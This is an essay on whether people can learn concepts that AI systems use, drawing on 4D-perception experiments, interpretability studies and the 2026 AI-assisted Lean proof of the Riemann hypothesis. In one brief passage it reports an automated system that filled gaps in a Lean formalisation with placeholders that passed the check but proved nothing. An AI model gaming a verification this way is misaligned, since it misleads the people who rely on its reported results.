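In one study, five adults practised navigating a four-dimensional maze on a computer at home for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. The screen showed a projection of the maze, with colours from red to blue marking the position along the fourth dimension. At the end of each maze, the participants had to point back to where they had started, and then learned how far off they were. They did better than two computer models that used only three-dimensional reasoning, and the researchers concluded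 that people can reason about four-dimensional space.

The psychologist Wang objected that people can solve this task without any sense of a fourth dimension. They can keep four running totals, one for each direction. Someone who has moved 3 steps along the first direction, 2 along the second, 1 backwards along the third and 4 along the fourth is at (3, 2, −1, 4). The way back is the same list with the signs reversed, (−3, −2, 1, −4). A participant who did this would be solving the maze by arithmetic, the way people count the corners of the tesseract.

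A second team showed four adults successive slices of four-dimensional shapes, as if they were walking through them along the fourth dimension. The participants estimated the distance between two corners or the tilt of a surface, without feedback. Their answers tracked the true values, accounting for 29% to 81% of the variation, depending on the person and the task. But Wang pointed out that a distance has only one dimension and a surface only two, so she asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional equivalent of volume, while the shapes rotated on a screen. Their estimates also rose with the true values. Other researchers then disputed whether even judging hypervolume requires people to represent four dimensions.

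The largest of the four studies had twelve participants, who spent up to three hours exploring a tesseract by changing the point of view. They then had to travel between checkpoints in the four-dimensional space around it. Eight succeeded, which meant reaching at least 70% of the checkpoints correctly, three did poorly, and one dropped out. In a second test, participants saw several views of a tesseract whose eight sides had different colours, and answered questions such as which colour was opposite green. Seven of twelve got at least 70% right. A person could answer such questions about an ordinary solid cube without picturing it, by noticing which colours never appear together in one view, and a similar trick might work for the tesseract.

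*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* describes a later virtual reality experiment in which people judged whether moving tesseracts kept their shape. The researchers distorted the tesseracts by shifting each corner. In pilot tests, large shifts could make people see connected three-dimensional objects instead of a four-dimensional one. This suggests that some people do have an impression of a four-dimensional object, but the evidence depends on how they describe what they see.

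Ogmen and colleagues compare the problem with old experiments on glasses that make the world look upside down. People who wore them struggled at first, but with practice could ride a bicycle through city streets. Their movements had adapted, but the world generally still looked upside down to them. Practice in four dimensions might likewise make participants better at the tasks without enabling them to imagine the space. That improvement would still refute the claim that people cannot learn to act in such a space at all.

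The maze study also found that practice does not always bring steady improvement. Participants improved quickly over about the first 20 laboratory trials, stayed at the same level for a long time, then improved again after about 160. A researcher who stopped at 100 trials might have mistaken this plateau for the limit of what participants could learn.

### What would count as evidence of closure?

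If researchers found a concept in a machine and could not teach it to anyone, they would have to show that the concept exists before treating the failure as evidence of cognitive closure. Otherwise people might be failing because there is nothing to learn. If the concept exists, strengthening or weakening it should change what the machine does, and another machine should be able to learn it from examples. Schut and colleagues' teaching filter is useful for this, provided that researchers do not discard every concept that seems difficult for people.

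The same people should also be able to learn other concepts of about the same size from the same amount of teaching. If they learned rules with a hundred parts but could not learn this one, which had ten, its size would probably not explain the failure. But the comparison depends on how the researchers measure size, since the parity rule is short only for someone who has the concept of an even number. A concept that is short in the machine's terms may be long in human terms until someone invents the right intermediate idea.

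The teaching would have to go well beyond what any of these experiments offered, with examples, written rules, new notation, computer tools and constant feedback, probably for years. The participants should include children, because Ogmen and colleagues raise the possibility that people lose the ability to represent higher dimensions early in life. The researchers also suggest that only some people may ever have this ability. An average score could hide the most important result, because if even a few people could learn the concept, human minds in general would not be closed to it.

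The tests would have to use new cases and rule out shortcuts like the running totals in the maze. A hard limit would seem more likely if people stayed at chance however long they practised than if they kept improving slowly. The most convincing evidence would be a successful prediction. A theory of how people form concepts might imply that they can learn some machine concepts but not others of the same size. If someone listed both kinds before the tests and the results matched, the theory would explain why people failed. No explanation of closure so far makes predictions this specific.

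A failure to teach people a concept is stronger evidence that they are closed to it if the teaching would probably have worked on a learnable concept. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that people are closed to the concept. A quick experiment might fail half the time even with a learnable concept, so its failure would raise the 1% only to about 2%. A long, careful programme might fail with only 5% of learnable concepts, so its failure would raise the 1% to about 17%. If a second, equally reliable programme with quite different methods also failed, the figure would be about 80%. These starting numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Repeated failures can keep raising the probability without making it certain, and they raise it much less if the programmes share a mistake, such as teaching in words something that people could learn only by practice.

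Most research on people and AI is closer to the quick experiment. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) looked again at 74 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback to any of their participants. When participants got explanations from the AI without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, though that result was uncertain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern, but an experiment without feedback is a poor test of what people can learn.

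No experiment could remove the remaining doubt, because researchers can try only the aids they have. But if one person learned the concept and could show it on fair tests, that would refute the claim that humans are closed to it. It still would not establish the learnability view, because there would always be other concepts to try.

In 1980 the best chess players, after more than a century of experience, still thought that two bishops could not usually beat a knight. Within five years Roycroft had won this ending from eight out of ten positions. A researcher who tested the best players in 1980 might reasonably have concluded that no human could learn to win it.

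## Do today's AI systems use concepts that people lack?

Teaching people a machine's concepts is only worth trying if people lack some of them. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have found many familiar concepts, but also patterns that no one had noticed.

### Human concepts inside networks

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, the program that Schut and colleagues later searched for new concepts. They chose concepts that a computer can calculate for any position, such as material balance and king safety. For each concept, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's activations to the concept's value in some positions, then checked whether it gave the right value in others. This worked for many of the concepts, although AlphaZero had never studied a human game. The program had apparently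 arrived at the same ideas as people independently, perhaps because those ideas help anyone who plays chess.

A search like this can find only the concepts on the researchers' list. It shows that someone can work out king safety from AlphaZero's activations, but not that AlphaZero uses king safety to choose its moves. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that most interpretability research has a similar bias. They compare it to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a vast universe. Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts such as sentiment and truth, because those are the concepts they look for. Even when researchers start without a list, they usually judge a pattern by whether somebody can label it. Schut and colleagues' novelty test is a partial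 exception, because it compared AlphaZero's games with human games instead of using a list of concepts.

### Do capable networks converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that capable networks come to represent the world in the same way, however engineers build and train them. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared language models with vision models, which learn from very different data, and reported that more capable models had more similar representations. If all capable networks did converge, it would be more plausible that people represent the world that way too.

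In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures, each paired with a text. A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each text. For each pair, researchers can find the ten pictures nearest to its picture and the ten texts nearest to its text, then count how many pairs appear in both groups. Two unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbours, because each group contains 10 of the 1,023 other pairs. The best score in Huh and colleagues' study was 16%, which is far above chance, but the models still disagreed about more than eight neighbours in ten.

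Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once. Gröger and colleagues show that these measures give larger models inflated scores. Larger models tend to represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and longer lists look more alike by chance when the sample is small. Deeper models also have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that pictures had the wrong partners, repeated the comparison, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

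*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in two ways. Counting shared neighbours ignores distances and covers only small groups of items, while the other measures depend on distances and cover all the items. The paper therefore adds a comparison that covers all the items but ignores distances. For each model, it joins the items into one network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that two models have in common. This agreement also grew with capability. Agreement weakened, both in small groups and across the whole network, when the distances had to match as well, so the models agreed more about which items were linked than about how far apart they were.

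*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing. One difficulty is what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern is active for horses and also for cows in poor light. It might mean "horse", in which case its activity for cows is an error, or it might mean "horse or dimly lit cow", in which case there is no error. Finding the same pattern in a second network would not show which meaning is correct.

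None of these comparisons included people. Pierucci and colleagues note that two networks could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept. The tests also used pictures and texts that people had put together, which favours distinctions people already make. A pattern that separate networks share is less likely to be an accident of training, but people may or may not be able to understand it.

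### Patterns that people do not notice

Researchers can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, but a network classifies it as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) built a training set entirely from such pictures, covering ten kinds of object, and gave each picture the label the network gave it. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs.

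The new network classified 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had chosen the false labels at random, so the visible content of the training pictures did not help predict the labels. The network must have learned from the changes that people could not see, and those changes must resemble patterns in ordinary photographs. In a harder version, all pictures of the same kind got the same false label, so the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. The network still classified 44% of the ordinary photographs correctly.

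The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, asks whether these patterns are real properties of dogs and cats that human vision ignores, or artefacts that arise from the way a network processes images, much as a lens flare arises from the way a camera handles light. An artefact can still be useful, since a photographer can tell from a flare that there is a bright light nearby. But if the patterns are artefacts, people who lack a concept of them are missing something about networks rather than about dogs and cats.

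Medical scans raise the same question. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays of various parts of the body, the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, although radiologists knew of no sign of race in such images. The networks still did well after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that they no longer looked like X-rays. Lotter (2024) later showed that the technical settings used to take and process X-rays influence these predictions. The networks may therefore be detecting, at least in part, differences in settings rather than in the body, and anyone can understand those. Ophthalmologists likewise learned to tell men's retinas from women's by a few ordinary features, although those features may not explain everything that networks use for this task.

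So people fail to notice some patterns that networks use. This is a limit of perception, and people could study these patterns with computers, as they study ultraviolet light with instruments. To show cognitive closure, someone would have to show that people could not form a true theory of the patterns even with computers.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use Ilyas and colleagues' result to support a broader view of AI. They call AI "strange", in contrast to "familiar" human intelligence, because it combines superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few people would make. They argue that such errors don't prove that a network understands nothing, as critics have often claimed, because optical illusions fool people too and nobody concludes that people are unintelligent. A system can also be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange,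 meaning that it acts as people do but uses different methods. They compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals that use different kinds of wing.

They also reject ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence. If they are right, a system could have a concept that people lack without being more intelligent than people overall.

However, a concept can be strange to people without being permanently beyond their grasp. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe familiarity as a matter of degree, and it depends on who is judging. AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line seemed strange to professionals in 2016, but they now consider it reasonable. Engineers can also understand both bat wings and fly wings, although the two work differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn, though, that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will misjudge what it is doing.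 That is a reason to expect slow progress in understanding AI systems, but not a permanent limit.

### Features with poor labels

Sparse autoencoders find features without a list of human concepts, so they might find a concept that McGrath and colleagues' method would miss. Kim and colleagues asked their three experts what had gone wrong with each badly explained feature. By the experts' rough totals, 43 to 46% of all the features were noise, and in another 5 to 9%, the explainer models had missed a pattern that a person could see. The noise could include concepts that the experts lacked. It could also include features that mix several unrelated meanings, which Kim and colleagues suggest might need their own category.

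Retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point is one way to tell noise from concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that reappeared after retraining had better label scores than those that did not. Even among features with good scores, the labels for those that disappeared were more often about spelling. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for features that reappeared, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32%, respectively. Some features that are hard to label are therefore probably products of one run of the autoencoder and are weak evidence about the language model.

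A concept without a name should be easy to recognise in new cases but hard to label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a test that could find such concepts. The researchers showed a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active and asked it to write ten similar ones, without asking what the passages had in common. They then checked whether the feature was active on the new passages. Some features passed this test but had poor label scores. Most of these features seemed understandable when the researchers looked at them, and the researchers attributed the poor scores to the automatic scoring.

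The test leaves out many features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 and kept 2,061, dropping those that were rarely active or did not respond reliably to short excerpts. An unfamiliar concept might well be rare or need a lot of context.

Tian and colleagues also found that, of 1,347 features with high label scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages that should have activated them. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of the passages that did not activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did. A feature can therefore have a good label and still depend on a distinction that people do not see.

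That distinction may not matter much, though. One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. People probably wouldn't divide words this way, but they can easily understand the rule. The autoencoder may also have caused the split, because its training rewards using few features at once, which can make a specific feature replace a general one.

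Full descriptions in English also leave something out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rebuilt Claude's activations from its own descriptions of them and captured about 75% of the variation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 70% for the model Qwen. The missing variation might include content that English cannot express, but it might also be noise or a result of too little training. The Qwen paper attributes its lower figure to having only a fifth as much data.

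Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that what language models do best cannot be written down as rules that people can read. If it could, the rules would amount to an expert system, a program built from explicit rules. Expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist. But the expert systems people built were short enough for people to write, so their weakness shows little about what a billion rules, each of them readable, could do. Nobody could read them all, but that would be a problem of size, not the kind of closure McGinn describes.

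### When a missing concept disturbs the others

People who lack a concept might still be able to detect that something is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But the Earth is round, so both distances get shorter when the traveller goes deeper underground, where they are measured around a smaller sphere. The traveller has no concept of depth, and finds that two distances that should change in opposite directions sometimes shrink together.

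Parisini and colleagues call this concept frustration. By their definition, a hidden concept frustrates two known ones when the signs of the three relations among them conflict. Here, both distances shrink as depth grows, so depth has a negative relation with each. Two negatives multiply to a positive, which suggests that the distances should rise and fall together, but on the surface their relation is negative.

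Parisini and colleagues detect frustration in a network by comparing a sparse autoencoder with a concept bottleneck model, which scores each input on concepts that people have chosen and predicts from those scores alone. They look for an autoencoder feature whose relations with two of the human concepts conflict with the relation between those two concepts. They give more weight to directions in the network's activity that affect the prediction. When they used ordinary geometry instead, they could not tell the round Earth from the flat one.

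Frustration also makes a bottleneck model less accurate. Under simplifying assumptions, Parisini and colleagues show that the best possible accuracy for a yes-or-no task is ½ + (1/π) arctan √(S/U). Here S is the useful signal that the known concepts carry, and U is the signal they cannot recover, plus noise. If S and U are equal, this limit is 75%. A hidden concept that works against the known ones can reduce S, and halving S lowers the limit to about 70%. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made the bottleneck models less accurate but had no such effect on models that were not restricted to the known concepts.

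They then tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the hidden concept was the intensity of sentiment, which goes with both. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, with wing pattern as the hidden concept. In both tasks, frustration fell when they added the hidden concept to the bottleneck model. The evidence is fairly weak, because both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

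The hidden concepts were also ordinary human ones that the researchers had left out on purpose. The experiments therefore show that the method can detect a missing concept, but not that a network has one that people lack. The method could still help find such a concept, because researchers do not have to know what is missing before they look. If no proposed concept reduced the frustration they found, they would have a good reason to study the feature causing it. McGinn's beings who cannot think of gaps inside matter are in a similar position when they see a lump shrink.

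### Which explanations can researchers rule out?

When nobody can label a feature, there are at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it | Can current methods rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is noise. | It disappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder, and changing it affects the model no more than a random change does. | Often. A feature that reappears and has specific effects is probably not noise. |
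| It mixes several meanings. | Its examples fall into groups, and each group has a clear label. | Only partly. The groups may have something in common that nobody has noticed. |
| The explainer model is too weak. | A better model or a person finds a good label. | No. A better explainer might always succeed. |
| People lack a word for it. | People who have seen some examples can sort new ones correctly. | Yes, for the people tested. If they cannot sort the examples, a new word alone will not help. |
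| People have not learned the concept yet. | People can sort the examples after long training. | No. Better or longer training might work. |
| People are closed to the concept. | Every other explanation fails. | Yes, if one person learns the concept. |

Current methods are therefore much better at showing that a feature is real than at showing that people cannot understand it. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns that researchers can find reliably and that change what a model does, but whose labels are poor or keep changing. They call such a pattern a xeno-representation if people have no adequate concept for it. All their examples are hypothetical, and some would be easy to understand once found, such as a pattern that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to both contain the letter "a".

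People might be able to learn even a confirmed xeno-representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien only if people cannot come to understand it, and researchers have found no such concept so far. This is weak evidence that none exist, because researchers have rarely looked for concepts without human labels.

Gemma's pattern 7541 is probably not noise, because pushing the model's activity along the pattern had recognisable effects. It could still be a mixture of meanings, or an abstract concept that nobody has recognised. One guess is that it holds a document's current main topic. To help find out, researchers could teach volunteers this guess and ask them to predict the pattern's effects on new documents. If the volunteers succeeded, people would not be closed to this concept, but failure might only mean that the guess was wrong.

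## What do AI proofs that people have not yet understood show?

A computer can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct even if nobody understands it. No such test exists for the label on a feature like Gemma's pattern 7541, so mathematics is a clearer example of how people can have a complete argument and know that it works without knowing why. This happened in November 2026 with the most famous open problem in mathematics.

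Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes have no factors except one and themselves, and they become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any limit. For example, there are 5,761,455 primes below 100 million, and the formula gives about 754 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 10,000 in this example. Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose values depend on the primes. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and Riemann proposed that they all lie on one straight line, apart from a family that mathematicians already understood. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

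On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found while working with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and did not write a paper in English.

### What a computer check settles

A Lean proof has to spell out every definition and inference. A small program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, contrast this with journal proofs, which skip steps, rely on what readers already know and often contain small mistakes. Mathematicians can check a journal proof only because they understand it. The kernel can check each step against the rules without any information about what the step is for or which of a million steps contains the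 main idea.

People still have to check that the code proves the theorem they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Park (2026) gives an example in *Automation Without Understanding*. An automated system tried to put a different AI result into Lean, whose libraries lacked the necessary number theory. The system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing.

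The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ruled out such problems the day after the release. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

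### Seventeen million lines

A person who read one line of the proof every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to finish it. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

Much of that length was unnecessary. Alpöge first said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this number was a joke, said the real figure was about 60,000, and expected most of the proof to be unnecessary. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, which would take about five months to read at the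 same speed.

Within ten days the proof had become roughly 58 times shorter, so its length on 20 November was little evidence of whether the argument was too big for people. The reading times are minimums, because a shorter proof may pack more into each line and nobody absorbs a line of advanced number theory in ten seconds.

Length is also a poor guide to how many ideas a proof contains. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports on another Lean library that is far longer than Alpöge's proof but establishes far less. It confirms the hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 100 million along Riemann's line, a result nobody had doubted. The library has 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and took more than 240,000 hours of processor time to build.

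### How much people understand so far

A few days after the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett quotes this remark and lists the follow-up work done by 30 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein had published a 265-page exposition, which three AI systems wrote at his direction, and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola had produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude, that states exactly which steps are still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki had built an interactive map of the proof with links to the code. The company Axiom had extended the method to a related hypothesis about whole families of number systems, though its result still assumes three published theorems.

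That is a lot for ten days, but it is hard to tell how much of it reflects human understanding. AI systems wrote most of the explanations, and Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, says that such texts often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new and interesting ones. Axiom's extension would be better evidence if people had done it by themselves, because applying an idea to a new case is part of understanding it. But McBurnett says that AI did much of the searching and drafting behind all these efforts. Adriazola's list of steps taken on trust may be the most informative, because it shows where the explanation is incomplete.

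As a practical test, Tao suggests asking whether the authors can give a clear and correct expert-level talk on their result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, evidently thinks mathematicians are some way from that. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute expects reaching "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

Mathematicians could read a rival proof in the ordinary way, but it failed. Alessandro Masullo announced the 940-page argument, which was written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

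### Did the proof need a new concept?

Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed no new kind of mathematics. Many people had expected that it would. Zador recalls Tao saying in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October, Tao still thought the hypothesis was beyond current AI.

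Zador also tried to measure how widely the proof draws on existing mathematics. He compared five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three found by people, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigned each file of a proof to a field using the file's name and the names of the results inside. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps in 12 fields and 29% of the links between steps joining two different fields. If this is right, part of the difficulty may have been that no one person knows so many fields well enough. A group could solve that problem by combining its members' knowledge, as physicists did with the Higgs boson.

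The map can't show that the proof contains nothing new, though. Every file had to go into one of 35 existing fields, so a new kind of mathematics would have ended up under an old heading. Zador also warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic. And if most of the 17 million lines are unnecessary, some of the 12 fields may be unnecessary too. Repeating the analysis on the shortened version would help show which ones are needed.

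A more basic reason to think that people have all the ingredients is that Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib. Anyone could therefore unfold each new term in it, definition by definition, into terms that mathematicians already use. But unfolding a definition does not show why it is useful. The proof may contain one definition that most of the argument depends on, among thousands of minor ones, and nobody would recognise its importance just by checking that the proof is correct.

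Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. McBurnett quotes his view that "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". This is compatible with Zador's report. A proof can do without a concept by spelling it out every time, but this makes the proof longer, just as someone without the idea of an even number needs a very long rule to state parity. If Alpöge is right, people could invent the missing concepts, and the proof would then become shorter and clearer.

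### AI results that experts absorbed

Experts have understood other AI proofs much faster. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had worked through it within two weeks. The proof connected old concepts in ways that nobody had noticed, although number theorists had long expected it to require new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn was one of the people working to understand the proof, and he already knew some of its techniques because he had helped to develop them.

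An earlier case concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among a given number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? For example, nine points in a three-by-three grid have 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit. It used class field towers, which people had developed in algebraic number theory for unrelated purposes.

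Nine mathematicians checked the argument and rewrote it in ordinary mathematical language in a companion paper published the same day. Park says they stated explicitly that people had to discuss, simplify and improve the machine's argument before the field could absorb it. A full computer check was harder, and one team formalised the result in Lean only by assuming the two deepest theorems it relies on. People therefore had a good explanation of this result before they had a complete formal proof, the reverse of what happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

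None of these three results seems to have needed a concept people could not form. The difference in speed probably comes more from length and presentation. The nine mathematicians had an argument they could discuss and simplify, while Alpöge gave his readers code.

A large backlog of proofs that nobody understands could also build up because too few experts are available to study them, even if people were capable of understanding every one. Tao mentions a public database of Erdős's problems that contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so. Tao expects mathematics to move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", with proofs arriving faster than anyone can digest them. Park adds that American universities are training fewer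 mathematicians just as the supply of machine proofs grows.

### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share and follow a real proof, and gain insight from it. By that standard, AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis. They point out that, for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then build on those ideas. A proof also gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves.

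This last point is a fair challenge to the Riemann proof. Nobody has read all 17 million lines, and people believe the result because they trust the programs that check it. But there are several of these programs, and anyone with a suitable computer can run them. Mathematicians also rely on each other for results outside their own areas, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

Their definition also has an awkward consequence. If mathematicians came to understand the proof in 2028, the hypothesis would change from unproved to proved, although nobody had altered the code. It is simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude proved it in 2026 and that people did not understand the proof at first. De Toffoli and Duede could still hold that the most valuable part of the work remained.

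Tao comes close to saying this. He calls a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified", and thinks authors should not publish one. But he treats verification and understanding as separate stages of one process. After a proof has been verified, someone has to write it up clearly, and other mathematicians have to digest and accept it. Eventually the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable, and wants mathematicians to get more credit for digesting proofs and less for being first.

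Tao also warns that an explanation can be too polished. In a paper written by a person, an apology or an unusually careful step often shows where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao found Jean Bourgain's papers very frustrating, but struggling through them taught him how Bourgain thought. An AI system that polishes every step equally may produce a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. So if people don't understand an idea after reading a machine's explanation, the explanation may be at fault even when it is accurate and well written.

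Tao describes understanding a proof as slow work, which fits a soft limit better than a hard one, but the work could still fail. Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. Perhaps no proof of the Riemann hypothesis is that small. People might then follow every step and still have no better answer to Buzzard's "why" than the proof itself. They would not necessarily be missing a concept, because there might be no simple reason to find.

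### Questions that people already had

Even if nobody ever understands the proof, it will not be an example of cognitive closure as Vlerick and Boudry interpret the term, because people already have the proof. It could show at most a lasting failure to grasp it.

The choice of problems limits the test further. Riemann and Erdős stated their questions in human concepts long before any machine answered them. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify Alpöge's proof only because experts had already confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was correct. A theorem whose statement nobody could understand would fail that check, however sound the proof was. Like the filters in the AlphaZero study, this procedure excludes the cases that would reveal most about closure. The AI systems also learned much of their mathematics from human writing, which makes them less likely to form new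 kinds of concepts.

Studying definitions that AI systems introduce for themselves would reveal more. Suppose one system kept using such a definition in proofs about many subjects, and other systems proved more theorems once they had it. Mathematicians might unfold the definition, study examples and practise with it for years, yet still be unable to say what it was for or predict where it would help. They would then have access to a concept, and not just to one long argument, without grasping it.

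## What does each view mean for interpreting systems more capable than us?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the set of concepts a machine uses with the set people understand. The two sets overlap; for example, AlphaZero and human chess players both seem to have the concept of king safety. People could learn many of the concepts that only the machine uses, given effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts are those that matter to the machine's computation but that people can never understand. If a capable network relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research may not be able to explain it.

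Explanatory optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system more capable than us (the strong form), or most of it (the weak form), given plenty of time, good explanations and aids such as memory devices. It covers only systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define, so at present a defender could dismiss any counterexample by saying that it falls outside the class. They acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the conjecture, but they argue that interpretability research depends on the weak form, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone makes a convincing case against it.

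The learnability view implies the strong form, because if people can learn every concept, none are alien. The closure view is compatible with both forms. McGinn could be right that people will never understand consciousness even if no neural network ever uses the concept they lack. Closure matters for interpretability only if a network uses a concept closed to people and that concept affects something they care about.

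In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading AI company describes a milestone at which a model does things that humans cannot understand, even with the model's best explanation. The researcher compares this to a ten-year-old being unable to understand how today's language models work. But a ten-year-old can grow up and study the subject, so the comparison supports the closure view only if adults are more like Nagel's imaginary people, who never develop past the age of nine.

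### The cost of learning

If people can learn every concept, the important question is how long the learning takes. Suppose researchers find 1,000 unfamiliar concepts in a new model, and one person needs 100 hours to learn each. Learning them all takes 100,000 hours, or about a year for 50 people working full-time. If a new model comes out every six months, the team can learn only 500 between releases. It will fall further behind with each release unless at least half of each model's concepts carry over from the one before.

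These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. Separately trained networks overlap to some extent in which things they represent as similar, so some concepts would probably carry over.

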